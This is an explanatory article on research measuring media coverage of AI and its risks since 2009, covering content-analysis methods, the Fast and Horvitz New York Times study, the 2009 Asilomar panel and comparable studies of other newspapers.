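# Media coverage of AI and its risks since 2009: newspapers, social media and the role of experts

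## How do researchers measure what the media say about AI?

Media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) is everything that newspapers, broadcasters, news sites and social media users publish about computer systems that do work people associate with human intelligence, such as translating a text or driving a car. For decades there was little of it. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) dates the start of a steep rise in the New York Times to late 2009. Coverage jumped again in many outlets after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some coverage deals with risks, which range from lost jobs and biased decisions to loss of control, in which humans would be unable to direct or stop powerful AI systems.

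Researchers mostly measure the amount and nature of this coverage through content analysis, in which people or software systematically code texts to count what they say and how they say it. Coding a text means assigning it to categories defined in a rulebook, called the codebook. A finding such as "the press has become more worried about AI" depends on a series of small decisions about what to read and what to count, and some of these can change the result.

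### Building the corpus

Researchers start by choosing outlets and dates, which, together with the search words, determine the corpus (the set of texts a study analyses). Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, used an archive of Austrian newspapers, magazines and broadcast transcripts from 1991 to 2018. The archive began with national newspapers and added other media during the 1990s. Because a rise in coverage during that decade might only reflect the archive's growth, they analysed trends in volume from 2000 onwards. Using a single newspaper avoids this problem but covers less of the media. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses only the Wall Street Journal, which suits a question about investors better than one about the general public.

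Researchers then choose search words. Brantner and Saurwein searched for the German terms for automation, robots, algorithms and artificial intelligence anywhere in an article, and got 45,034 hits. That was too many to read, so they drew a random sample of 1,500. In a trial batch of 200, 35 articles mentioned automation only in passing (one was a television listing for the film *A.I.*) and seven had nothing to do with it, including a report on ski jumpers who were "automating" their jump. Of the 1,500 articles in the sample, 1,176 were relevant enough to code.

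Two measures describe how well a search has worked. Precision is the share of the retrieved articles that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant articles in the archive that the search retrieved. Suppose an archive holds 100 articles about AI, and a search returns 120 articles, of which 80 are about AI. Precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%, and recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Adding "robot" to the search might raise recall but also bring in reviews of robot vacuum cleaners. Stryker and colleagues (2006), in *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis*, proposed both measures as tests for news searches. Recall is harder to establish because nobody has a list of the articles a search missed. Researchers usually get around this by running a deliberately broad search first, having people read a sample of the results, and testing narrower searches against those readers'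 judgments. *Search term validation in agricultural economics* (Völker, Hirschauer and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure step by step.

*Noise Pollution* (Mahl and colleagues, 2022) compared an untested keyword search with a tested one, using coverage of climate change in 56 online news outlets from 19 countries. The untested search, for "climate change" or "global warming", returned 97,828 articles, but only about 56% of a hand-checked sample were about the subject. The tested search returned 45,532, with a precision of 86% (the share of results that were relevant) and a recall of 83% (the share of relevant articles it found). Both searches showed a similar trend in attention over five years, but attention peaked in January 2017 in the untested search and in June in the tested one. An untested search for AI coverage can therefore still show that coverage has grown over a decade,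 but it may get the month of a peak wrong, so it is less reliable for showing that an open letter or an accident set off a wave of articles. Among 105 automated content analyses in the social sciences, Mahl and colleagues found that 73% stated their search words but only 12% reported any measure of how well the words worked.

### Why "AI", "robot" and "algorithm" give different answers

Even when every article a search returns is relevant, the results cover only the topics named in the search terms, and the press writes about robots differently from how it writes about algorithms. After their joint search, Brantner and Saurwein manually sorted the 1,176 Austrian articles by main subject and scored their tone from −2 (negative) to +2 (positive).

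| Subject | Share of articles | Average tone | Articles mentioning a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 56.6% | 0.58 | 31.8% |
| Automation in general | 18.6% | 0.55 | 43.4% |
| AI | 15.1% | 0.40 | 48.0% |
| Algorithms | 9.7% | 0.01 | 61.4% |

These figures compare subjects, so a search for a single word would not reproduce them exactly. Still, searching only for "robot" would probably return more articles, with a more positive tone, than searching only for "algorithm". Brantner and Saurwein attribute the less positive tone of articles about algorithms to recent criticism of algorithmic bias and opacity.

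Changes over time are also hard to measure. Nearly three-quarters of the Austrian articles on AI came from the last three years studied, 2016 to 2018. Part of such a rise may reflect a change in vocabulary. If a newspaper used to write that an algorithm picks the posts on a social network and now writes that AI does, a search for "AI" will show growth even if the reporting has stayed the same. Fast and Horvitz searched more broadly, for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "robot", and had readers remove irrelevant results. Scholars offer little help in defining the term. Lock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Types, methods, and evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) in public communication research*, reviewed 198 empirical studies from the years up to 2022 and found that 11 explicitly defined AI.

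### Volume, tone, frame and concern

Coders can record different things about the same text, such as this invented sentence: "Hospitals are buying diagnostic AI so fast that doctors may soon be unable to overrule it, and regulators should step in before patients are harmed."

When researchers measure volume, the sentence only adds its article to the count of articles on AI, whatever it says. When they measure tone, meaning how favourable or unfavourable a text is towards AI, a human coder would mark the sentence as negative, perhaps −1 on the Austrian scale. Many studies instead use sentiment analysis, software that scores how positive or negative the words are. Its scores can differ from a human coder's. For example, "AI may soon defeat a brutal killer, pancreatic cancer" is hopeful about AI but uses grim words. Fast and Horvitz preferred human ratings because ordinary sentiment analysis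 does not capture optimism or pessimism about a technology's future.

A frame is the angle from which a text presents its subject. In the standard definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), a writer frames a subject by picking out certain parts of it and giving them prominence, which favours one definition of the problem, one account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. The hospital sentence contains all four. The problem is that doctors lose the final say, the cause is haste, the wrong is that patients bear the consequences, and the remedy is regulation. A business reporter could describe the same purchases as a growing market and leave out the doctors, and Entman considers such omissions as important as what a text includes. To illustrate the power of framing, he cites an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against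 a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

Entman also criticized how coders measure tone. They often add up the positive and negative statements in a text and treat the balance as its message, although readers may remember a single vivid statement better than many dull ones.

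The last kind of measure is whether a text contains a specific concern, such as loss of control. Whether the hospital sentence counts depends on the codebook. Fast and Horvitz defined the concern as humans losing control of powerful AI systems and gave as an example Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films. A diagnostic tool that doctors cannot overrule hardly fits that definition, but it fits well in Brantner and Saurwein's broader category, "loss of human autonomy, sovereignty, and control". Two careful teams could therefore report different rates of the same fear from the same text. Articles that raise a concern are also not always hostile in tone. Austrian articles that mentioned a risk averaged −0.13, close to neutral, against 0.90 for the others.

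Existential risk needs a stricter test. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He excluded disasters that humanity could recover from, even a world war fought with conventional weapons. Mass unemployment caused by AI would therefore not normally qualify, and loss of control might not either, since a system that nobody can stop could still do only limited damage. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, acknowledged that the term is jargon and suggested that "extinction risk" is sometimes clearer. Journalists may write "the end of humanity" instead, and a search for "existential risk" alone will miss those articles.

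### Checking the coders

Because coding depends heavily on judgement, at least two people normally code the same sample of texts independently. If they agree, the coding is reliable, meaning that others could repeat it and get the same result. Agreement does not show that the coding is valid, meaning that it measures what the researchers intended, because both coders can misread a text in the same way.

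Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who guess will often give the same answer. Researchers correct for this. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two coders, is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

When Lock and colleagues coded whether studies made normative statements (statements about what ought to be), their coders agreed in 60% of cases. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0, meaning that chance alone would have produced the 60%. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of coders. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and 0.8 is the usual minimum. Völker and colleagues had three people code fresh batches of 100 articles and rewrote the rules after each round until alpha reached 0.8. Brantner and Saurwein reported values from 0.85 to 1.

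When several coders read each text, researchers must decide how many votes a label needs. Fast and Horvitz had three paid workers read each paragraph, and tested different thresholds on one concern, military uses of AI. Requiring one vote gave 81% precision. Requiring two raised precision to 100% but lowered recall to 59%, and requiring three lowered recall to 18%. They chose one vote, so their counts of concerns probably include some false alarms.

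Researchers now use language models for some of this work. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human coders and older software on 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. The human coders consistently did better than the language models, and on some tasks so did smaller, simpler language models. Newer models may well close that gap, but a study that relies on one still has to show that it matches human coders on a sample that people have coded.

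### From counts to trends

Raw article counts are misleading when a newspaper grows or shrinks, so researchers use share of coverage, which is the number of articles on a subject divided by all articles published in the same period. The share for a particular concern about AI can be calculated with either of two denominators, which give very different impressions. The numbers below are invented.

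| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles in the paper | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| Articles on AI | 100 (0.1% of all) | 400 (0.4% of all) | fourfold |
| AI articles that mention loss of control | 2 (2% of AI articles) | 24 (6% of AI articles) | threefold as a share of AI articles |
| The same articles as a share of the whole paper | 0.002% | 0.024% | twelvefold |

If the share of newspaper articles about AI rises fourfold and the share of those articles that express a worry rises threefold, the worry appears in twelve times as large a share of all articles. The threefold rise shows whether writers on AI have become more worried, while the twelvefold rise shows how much more often a regular reader meets the worry. Both figures are correct. Fast and Horvitz measured the two steps separately, dividing AI articles by all articles and each concern by AI articles, whereas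 *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* tracks articles on AI risk as a yearly share of Wall Street Journal articles. Readers who compare the two studies without noticing the different denominators will think they disagree more than they do.

The example also shows that a share based on only a few articles can change sharply. In the first year, the concern appears in two articles, and one more would have raised its share by half. Real data can be nearly as sparse. Fast and Horvitz had only 231 mentions of loss of control to analyze, spread over thirty years.

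### Agenda-setting, and the state of the field

Article counts matter mainly because coverage may affect people. The best-known theory of how it does so is agenda-setting, which holds that the media influence which subjects people and politicians think important. Agenda-setting concerns how much attention a subject gets, so researchers study it with measures of volume, while framing concerns how people understand the subject once they attend to it. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the theory in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters what the government should concentrate on, and coded the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The emphasis of the main news items matched the voters' priorities almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967. McCombs and Shaw warned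 that this did not prove that the media had set those priorities. Editors may follow the public's worries, or both may follow events.

In a review of the field, *The coverage of AI in the news media*, Sanguinetti (2025) found 55 journal articles published between 2020 and March 2025, with output growing after ChatGPT's release. Hardly any linked coverage to public opinion, though several called for such research. Nearly as few examined why newsrooms cover AI as they do. One that did combined an analysis of Canadian coverage with a survey of the journalists who wrote it.

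Research leans heavily towards English-language print media. Of the 55 articles Sanguinetti reviewed, 23 dealt only with English-language media, ten compared countries or regions, and four looked at pictures. A recent comparative study, *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), puts North American news narratives in global perspective. Sanguinetti left out conference papers and studies of social media alone, so the full literature is larger, but still not large. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), the study of AI discourse at scale "remains relatively small".

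## What did thirty years of the New York Times show?

The share of New York Times articles that mention AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995 and began a steep rise in late 2009, according to a study by Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. They circulated the study in 2016 and published it in February 2017 in the proceedings of an AI conference. Ten years later, *Method, Mind, and Morality* still gives it as the first example of large-scale research on how people discuss AI. Fast and Horvitz also examined the tone of the coverage and the hopes and fears it contained. The overall tone hardly changed, but some fears became much more common.

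### From three million articles to 8,000 paragraphs

Fast and Horvitz collected every article the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. Their search words matched more than 8,000 paragraphs. They chose paragraphs as a compromise between sentences and whole articles, because a reader who sees only one sentence may not know that "its advancement" refers to AI, and a reader judging a whole article will often miss the relevant passage.

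They recruited the three raters for each paragraph through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, at 15 cents per task. The total of $3,825 implies about 8,500 paragraphs. Raters used five-point scales to score how closely each paragraph related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future. They also answered yes or no for each of eight hopes and seven concerns. The hopes included better healthcare, education and transport. The concerns were loss of control, lost jobs, military uses, machines that lack ethics, a lack of progress, a harmful merging of humans with machines, and a harmful "singularity" (a hypothetical point when machines become more intelligent than humans and transform the world).

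Fast and Horvitz then used the paragraph ratings to classify whole articles. They kept only paragraphs with an average relevance above 3, and called an article optimistic if its average attitude score was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below 3. A mildly optimistic article therefore counts as much as a very optimistic one. They counted an article as expressing a particular hope or concern if at least one of its paragraphs had that label.

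The raters agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz gave no figure corrected for chance agreement. If 70% of the paragraphs were optimistic, two people guessing in that proportion would agree 58% of the time, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.29. The tone ratings for a single paragraph are therefore unreliable. The yearly figures are more reliable, because random errors tend to cancel out when three raters score each of several hundred paragraphs.

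Fast and Horvitz tested their voting rules for hopes and concerns on every paragraph that at least one rater had marked as mentioning military uses. The last column below follows from their results.

| Votes required | Precision | Recall | Out of 100 paragraphs marked by at least one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 100 kept, 81 of them correct |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 48 kept, all correct |
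| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 15 kept, all correct |

Recall in the first row is perfect by definition. Fast and Horvitz did not check the paragraphs that no rater had marked, so their test leaves out any case that all three raters missed. They acknowledged this and called the measure a proxy for recall. They required only one vote because many of the concerns were so rare that a stricter rule would have left too little to analyse.

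### A low in 1995 and a rise from late 2009

The fall after 1987 coincides with the start of an "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, traces the preceding boom to expert systems, programs that imitate the knowledge of specialists such as doctors or chemists. American researchers won money for them partly by warning that Japan would otherwise dominate the computer industry. The programs disappointed their buyers, and the boom had collapsed by the end of the 1980s. In Fast and Horvitz's data from the Times, complaints about a lack of progress peaked in 1988. Garvey places AI's lowest point in 1996, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue, and the start of its recovery in 1997, when Deep Blue won the rematch. Garvey's low point is close to the one Fast and Horvitz found in the Times.

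The later rise was much larger. In an article for general readers, Fast and Horvitz reported that the share of Times articles discussing AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009. The 2016 figure covers only the first five months of the year.

Throughout the thirty years, the Times published roughly two to three times as many optimistic articles on AI as pessimistic ones. Both kinds multiplied after 2009. Fast and Horvitz called the levels of optimism and pessimism "balanced", by which they seem to mean that this ratio stayed about the same. Later writers have sometimes misreported this result. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, says the study showed coverage moving from largely optimistic to more critical. Fast and Horvitz found that particular concerns had grown, but they found no such change in overall tone. Both findings can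 be true because some hopes grew too, and an article can mention a danger and still be hopeful overall.

The newspaper's subject keywords show how much the meaning of AI changed. Fast and Horvitz looked for keywords that appeared unusually often on articles about AI, compared with the rest of the newspaper. In the late 1980s these included "space weapons", because of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. "Chess" appeared in the late 1990s, "search engines" from 2005, and "driverless vehicles" after 2010. "Doomsday" also appeared after 2010, but a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify, so it may reflect very few stories.

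### Before 1986

The newspaper's full text was available only from 1986, so for the previous thirty years Fast and Horvitz used abstracts, the short summaries in its archive. Only 40 abstracts mentioned AI and 247 mentioned robots, too few to measure trends. In the 1950s, "robot" usually meant a guided missile, and in the 1960s and 1970s it often meant a spacecraft. Interest in AI grew in the early 1980s. Abstracts from those years include the first worry that AI would take jobs, the first report of a robot killing someone (a factory worker, by a mechanical arm), and the first use in healthcare, a robot to prepare meals for quadriplegics.

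The first abstract to mention AI dates from 1977, but the New York Times was covering the subject by 1958, when it reported on the perceptron, an early machine modelled on the brain's network of neurons. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes the headline as "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser". Worry about jobs is also older than the abstracts suggest. According to Garvey, the US Department of Labor listed more than 800 publications on the effects of automation from 1956 to 1963, and President Kennedy called technological unemployment the main domestic challenge of the 1960s. People in those years wrote about "automation" or "cybernation", which a search for "AI" and "robot" misses.

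### Which hopes and fears grew

Among the concerns that Fast and Horvitz tracked, loss of control of AI rose most strikingly. The share of AI articles that raised it in recent years was more than three times the share in the 1980s. The fear that AI would destroy jobs also rose sharply, while the hope that it would make work easier or unnecessary became less common.

Concern about machines without ethics also grew, partly for the same reasons as concern about loss of control. One article that Fast and Horvitz quote, from the mid-2010s, discusses the worries of the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and warns that machines may soon make decisions like humans but "don't have morality". In their article for general readers, Fast and Horvitz also pointed to a more practical cause, the decisions that self-driving cars have to make.

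Hopes for healthcare and education increased too. A 2003 story described systems that would check whether a patient had remembered to drink, and a 2013 story reported that IBM's Watson, a computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, was learning to help doctors make diagnoses. Complaints about a lack of progress declined after 1988, apart from a small recent increase. Many of the recent articles with that label were about past disappointments, so the increase does not show that reporters thought AI had stalled again.

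The fourfold rise in AI coverage is measured from 2009, while the threefold rise in the share of it mentioning loss of control is measured from the 1980s, before coverage fell to its low. Because the starting points differ, the two figures cannot be multiplied to get a twelvefold rise in coverage of loss of control. Fast and Horvitz did not publish the share of all Times articles that mentioned loss of control.

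### How much can 231 mentions show?

The finding on loss of control depends on 231 mentions in about thirty years and five months, or 7.6 a year. If the precision of 0.81 measured for military uses also applied here, about 187 of them would be real and 44 false, leaving about six real mentions a year. A two-vote rule with the recall measured for military uses would have kept only about 110, fewer than four a year. The real precision could be higher or lower, but raters may well have made more mistakes with "loss of control" because it is a vaguer idea than a robotic soldier or an armed drone. Several mentions may also come from one article, so the trend may be based on even fewer articles.

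These errors would not necessarily create a false trend. If about a fifth of the labels were wrong in every period, the tripling would remain. If raters mislabelled a fixed share of all AI articles, the measured rise would be too small. For example, if the true share grew from 1% to 4% and raters wrongly added one percentage point in both periods, the measured share would grow from 2% to 5%, which is two and a half times instead of four. Raters would have to make more mistakes with recent articles to create a false rise. That could happen if, for example, recent stories mention killer robots from films more often, but Fast and Horvitz did not test precision by decade.

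Chance is a bigger problem for the early years. Fast and Horvitz do not say how many of the mentions date from the 1980s, but if there were 12, the count would typically vary by about 3.5, or 29%, because counts of rare events vary by about their square root. Even if the raters made no errors, a measured tripling could easily reflect a true increase of between 2.3 and 4.2 times. So fear of losing control very probably became more common as a share of AI articles, but "more than triple" is not a precise estimate. There are also too few mentions to show a change from one year to the next.

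Fast and Horvitz looked for the same trend on Reddit, a large discussion site. They used the rated Times paragraphs to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to mention loss of control, giving more weight to words that are common in that text but rare elsewhere. They counted a post only if the estimated probability was above 0.9, and the program labelled 80 of 100 sampled Reddit posts correctly. They ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that contained "artificial intelligence". The share of posts expressing fear of losing control changed over time in a similar way to the share in the Times.

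The match with Reddit makes it less likely that the later part of the trend is peculiar to one newspaper. But the check starts in 2010, so it cannot confirm the comparison with the 1980s or the rise in volume from late 2009. The classifier was also trained on Times text to detect fear of losing control, so it could miss Reddit users who expressed that fear in other words. Reddit users often share and discuss news stories, so the two sources are not fully independent. Fast and Horvitz treated the match as some evidence that their results extend to the public, whose views may differ from what newspapers print.

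### The 2009 Asilomar meeting

Fast and Horvitz wrote that the cause of the rise in coverage "is unclear". They noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Horvitz had helped to organise that meeting. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he commissioned a panel on AI's long-term effects on society, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about the loss of human control and to consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. AAAI lists 25 panel members and dates the meeting to February 21 and 22, 2009.

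John Markoff, who wrote the Times story, later told Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016) that Horvitz wanted to answer a 2000 magazine article by Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had described AI and robotics as threats to human survival. The venue also had a precedent in a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where molecular biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, a technique for altering genetic material, during a moratorium on such research.

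The AI researchers did not feel the same urgency. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report dated August 2009 (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described progress in the field as "relatively graceful" and said AI scientists often found it disappointingly slow. The panel was sceptical about large-scale loss of control and an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One of its three groups proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. The other two dealt with nearer-term problems, including privacy, criminals using AI in malicious software, legal liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and machines that imitate emotions. The panel still supported more research on checking how complex systems behave, and some members wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion.

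Panel members presented highlights on July 15 at IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference in Pasadena, according to its programme. The Times published Markoff's story ten days later, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". In the blog post *The Singularity* (2009), a computer scientist who knew several of the panelists confirmed that the story ran on the front page that Sunday and wrote that it "read a bit like a bad science fiction story".

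Markoff described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, and as debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Other outlets repeated the alarm. Voice of San Diego (2009) reported on drones that were becoming better at killing and robots that were taking jobs. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* asked whether people should fear dangerous AI any time soon, and answered, "A growing number of scientists say yes". The panel's own view was closer to no. Markoff later told Robohub that he had been "really a messenger" and that the panel's final conclusions were "somewhat anti-climactic". In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides of a later talk, Selman also recalled that the panel saw no great urgency and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. He added that many AI researchers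 had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

A meeting held partly to calm fears about AI led to a front-page story about those fears. Fast and Horvitz quote the story as an example of coverage about loss of control.

### Did either development cause the rise?

Fast and Horvitz did not test their two candidate causes, and both have problems. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. "Deep learning" uses networks with several layers. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) places the start of the deep learning era between 2009 and 2012, and cites a 2009 workshop on speech recognition as an early sign. The revival of neural networks was therefore only beginning when coverage started to rise in 2009. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, writes that the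 technique attracted little attention before 2012 and reached the front page of the Times late that year. Reporters may have written earlier about products that improved because of it, but the revival explains the growth in coverage after 2012 better than the start of the rise.

The Asilomar story did appear before late 2009, but a single article could have raised coverage for years only by changing what other journalists and editors chose to write about. If a story about dangerous machines had set off the rise, one might also expect pessimistic articles to have increased faster than optimistic ones, and they did not. Fast and Horvitz counted articles by year, so their data cannot show whether coverage rose before the story appeared in July 2009 or only after it.

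Decisions inside the newspaper may also have mattered, though Fast and Horvitz do not discuss this. Markoff told Robohub that he eventually made AI and robotics his main subject because he was tired of writing the same story about computer security, and because AI seemed to be making more progress. In 2010 the Times ran a series on recent advances in AI and robotics called "Smarter Than You Think", which included *Computers Learn to Listen, and Some Talk Back*. In *AI in the New York Times* (2010), a blogger found it remarkable that the paper had published three articles in one month that took AI seriously.

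When a newspaper publishes few articles on a subject, a series and one keen reporter can noticeably raise the yearly share. Individual reporters can matter in larger bodies of coverage too. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles from four outlets, more than 200 of them by one journalist, Cade Metz. This explanation is compatible with the others, since Markoff changed subjects partly because the technology was improving. Counting articles by month and by reporter, with and without the 2010 series, would help separate the explanations. Microsoft's *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers the study's data for download, so other researchers can at least recheck the published trends.

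Horvitz chaired the Asilomar panel, which matters when judging the explanation. The study's citations link him to the panel, but its text does not say that he chaired it. The list of hopes and concerns also drew on that panel and on the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford programme that he proposed in 2014. In his framing memo for the programme, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz expected the harm from delays in using AI to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. He also asked whether anxiety about loss of control might slow down valuable research. Two years later, Fast and Horvitz wrote that public fears had grown while experts had become more sceptical about rapid progress, and warned that this could lead to badly designed regulation. Nothing suggests that these views distorted the counts, which depended on paid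 raters. But they may have influenced which explanations Horvitz considered, and readers should not take the study's mention of Asilomar as independent evidence that the meeting had a large effect.

The study also covers only one newspaper, so a change of policy in one newsroom could look like a change in the whole press. Some later research has the same problem. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, the New York Times is the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies of AI coverage. When those studies agree with Fast and Horvitz, it may be partly because they use the same articles.

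## Did other newspapers show the same rise?

Other newspapers also wrote far more about AI during the 2010s, but most of the measured growth outside the New York Times came after 2014. This is consistent with Fast and Horvitz's finding that the rise in the Times began in late 2009, because coverage can start growing and still be rare for several years. The growth after 2014 is better supported than the 2009 start, since few other studies include the years before 2009.

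### Five American newspapers

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found a rise in articles mentioning "artificial intelligence" across USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. The number grew between January 2009 and 16 September 2018, especially from 2016. The paper reports 2,485 articles, but its counts for the five newspapers add up to only 2,211. The New York Times, which Fast and Horvitz also studied, supplied 1,475 articles, so the paper is only partly an independent check on their results.

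Chuan and colleagues drew a sample of 399 articles for closer reading, keeping each year's share roughly the same as in the full collection. Dividing the counts in their results by the matching percentages gives the number of sampled articles from each year, which shows how coverage rose over time.

| 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (to 16 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
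| 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 67 | 123 | 142 |

Coverage grew about two and a half times from 2009 to 2014, then about twelve times from 2014 to 2017, from 10 articles to 123. The last three years account for 83% of the sample. The early figures are so small that rounding could change them noticeably, but it could not produce the later jump. These are article counts, not shares of coverage, but that could not explain the jump either unless the newspapers themselves had grown enormously.

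The same figures are weak evidence that the rise began in 2009. Chuan and colleagues started in that year because Fast and Horvitz had already dated the rise to it, so they had almost no earlier coverage for comparison. Their American study shows that coverage kept growing after 2009, which would also be true if the growth had begun in 2005. Brantner and Saurwein nevertheless write that the study "confirmed" the increase since 2009.

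### Austria and Germany

The Austrian archive is a better test because it can be used to study trends from 2000 onward. Brantner and Saurwein found that combined coverage of robots, algorithms, AI and automation increased particularly from 2015, and coverage of AI from 2016. Almost 40% of the articles on AI came from 2018. The archive took in less text in 2018 than in 2011, so its growth cannot explain the increase.

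Brantner and Saurwein report no turning point in 2009, but their sample could easily have missed one. Only about 45 of its articles on AI come from the 25 years before 2016, or fewer than two a year. If Austrian coverage of AI had doubled in 2009, the sample might have gained one or two articles.

In Germany, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, wrote that AI "was only a niche topic" in the news until the mid-2010s, citing Fast and Horvitz. This is compatible with Fast and Horvitz's finding that coverage began to rise in 2009, because coverage can double from almost nothing and still be small.

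Their own data cover only 2018 to 2021. They collected 4,968 articles from high-circulation national and regional outlets and from specialist technology media, keeping only those with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or introduction. Coverage rose from 194 articles in the first quarter of 2018 to about 435 a year later, just after the German government published its AI strategy. It fell back almost to its starting level in 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, and recovered in 2021, when the European Union was debating its AI Act. Coverage varied most in the regional press, where it fell to between a fifth and a third of its peak, while it hardly changed in specialist media. AI had become a regular subject by then, but many local editors dropped it when there was more urgent news.

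### When the rise began and when AI became prominent

If a newspaper published 20 articles on AI in 2009 and the number doubled every two years, it would publish 40 in 2011, 80 in 2013, 160 in 2015 and 320 in 2017. The growth rate never changes, but the first few years look almost flat on an ordinary chart. Most people would say that coverage took off around 2015, while someone looking for the first increase would say 2009.

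Coverage also accelerated in the five American newspapers. At the rates in the table, it doubled about every four years before 2014 and about every ten months between 2014 and 2017. So the growth rate itself rose in the mid-2010s, and this was not just the point at which steady growth became visible.

Search words also affect when the rise appears. From 2009 to 2016, the number of articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample of five newspapers rose about seventeenfold, while Fast and Horvitz found a roughly fourfold rise in the New York Times, which supplied most of that sample. Part of the gap may come from the other four newspapers, or from counting articles instead of shares. But Fast and Horvitz also searched for "robot", a word that newspapers had used for decades. If a newspaper runs 100 articles a year about robots while its articles about AI increase from 10 to 100, a search for AI alone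 shows a tenfold rise, and a search for both shows less than a doubling. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone will therefore tend to show a steeper rise, and a later one if journalists adopted the term late, as the Austrian figures suggest.

Few collections go back far enough to test the 2009 date. Brantner and Saurwein cite a study by Sun and colleagues of four American and British newspapers from 1977 to 2019, in which coverage "spiked drastically in recent five years". This again suggests that coverage grew fastest in the mid-2010s. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the New York Times among the four newspapers. It also cites an analysis of the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo that found AI becoming ubiquitous in the mid-2010s.

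Larger international studies mostly start too late to show whether other newspapers had the same rise. A comparison of 38,787 newspaper articles from 12 countries begins in 2010. Freie Universität Berlin (2026) summarised a study by Bárbara Mota that also begins in 2010 and covers six newspapers from the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and six from the Global South. Mota studied when AI became a political subject. Her first turning point is 2018, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data in political campaigns. Her second is the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

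| Study | Media | Years | Could it detect a rise that began in 2009? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | New York Times | 1986–2016 | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Four US and British newspapers | 1977–2019 | Yes, but the Times is one of the four |
| Brantner and Saurwein | Austrian news media | 2000–2018 for trends | Only a large one, because early articles on AI are so few |
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers | 2009–2018 | No |
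| 12-country comparison | Newspapers in 12 countries | 2010–2023 | No |
| Mota | Twelve newspapers, North and South | 2010–2024 | No |
| Kieslich and colleagues | German print and online news | 2018–2021 | No |

AI probably began to get more coverage in the New York Times in late 2009 and became a prominent subject in American, British and Austrian news between about 2015 and 2018. Coverage in other newspapers may also have begun to rise slowly around 2009, but nobody has shown that it did. Monthly counts of AI articles in several newspapers with complete archives back to 2000, using the same search words for each, would probably settle the question.

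### Business everywhere, with different concerns

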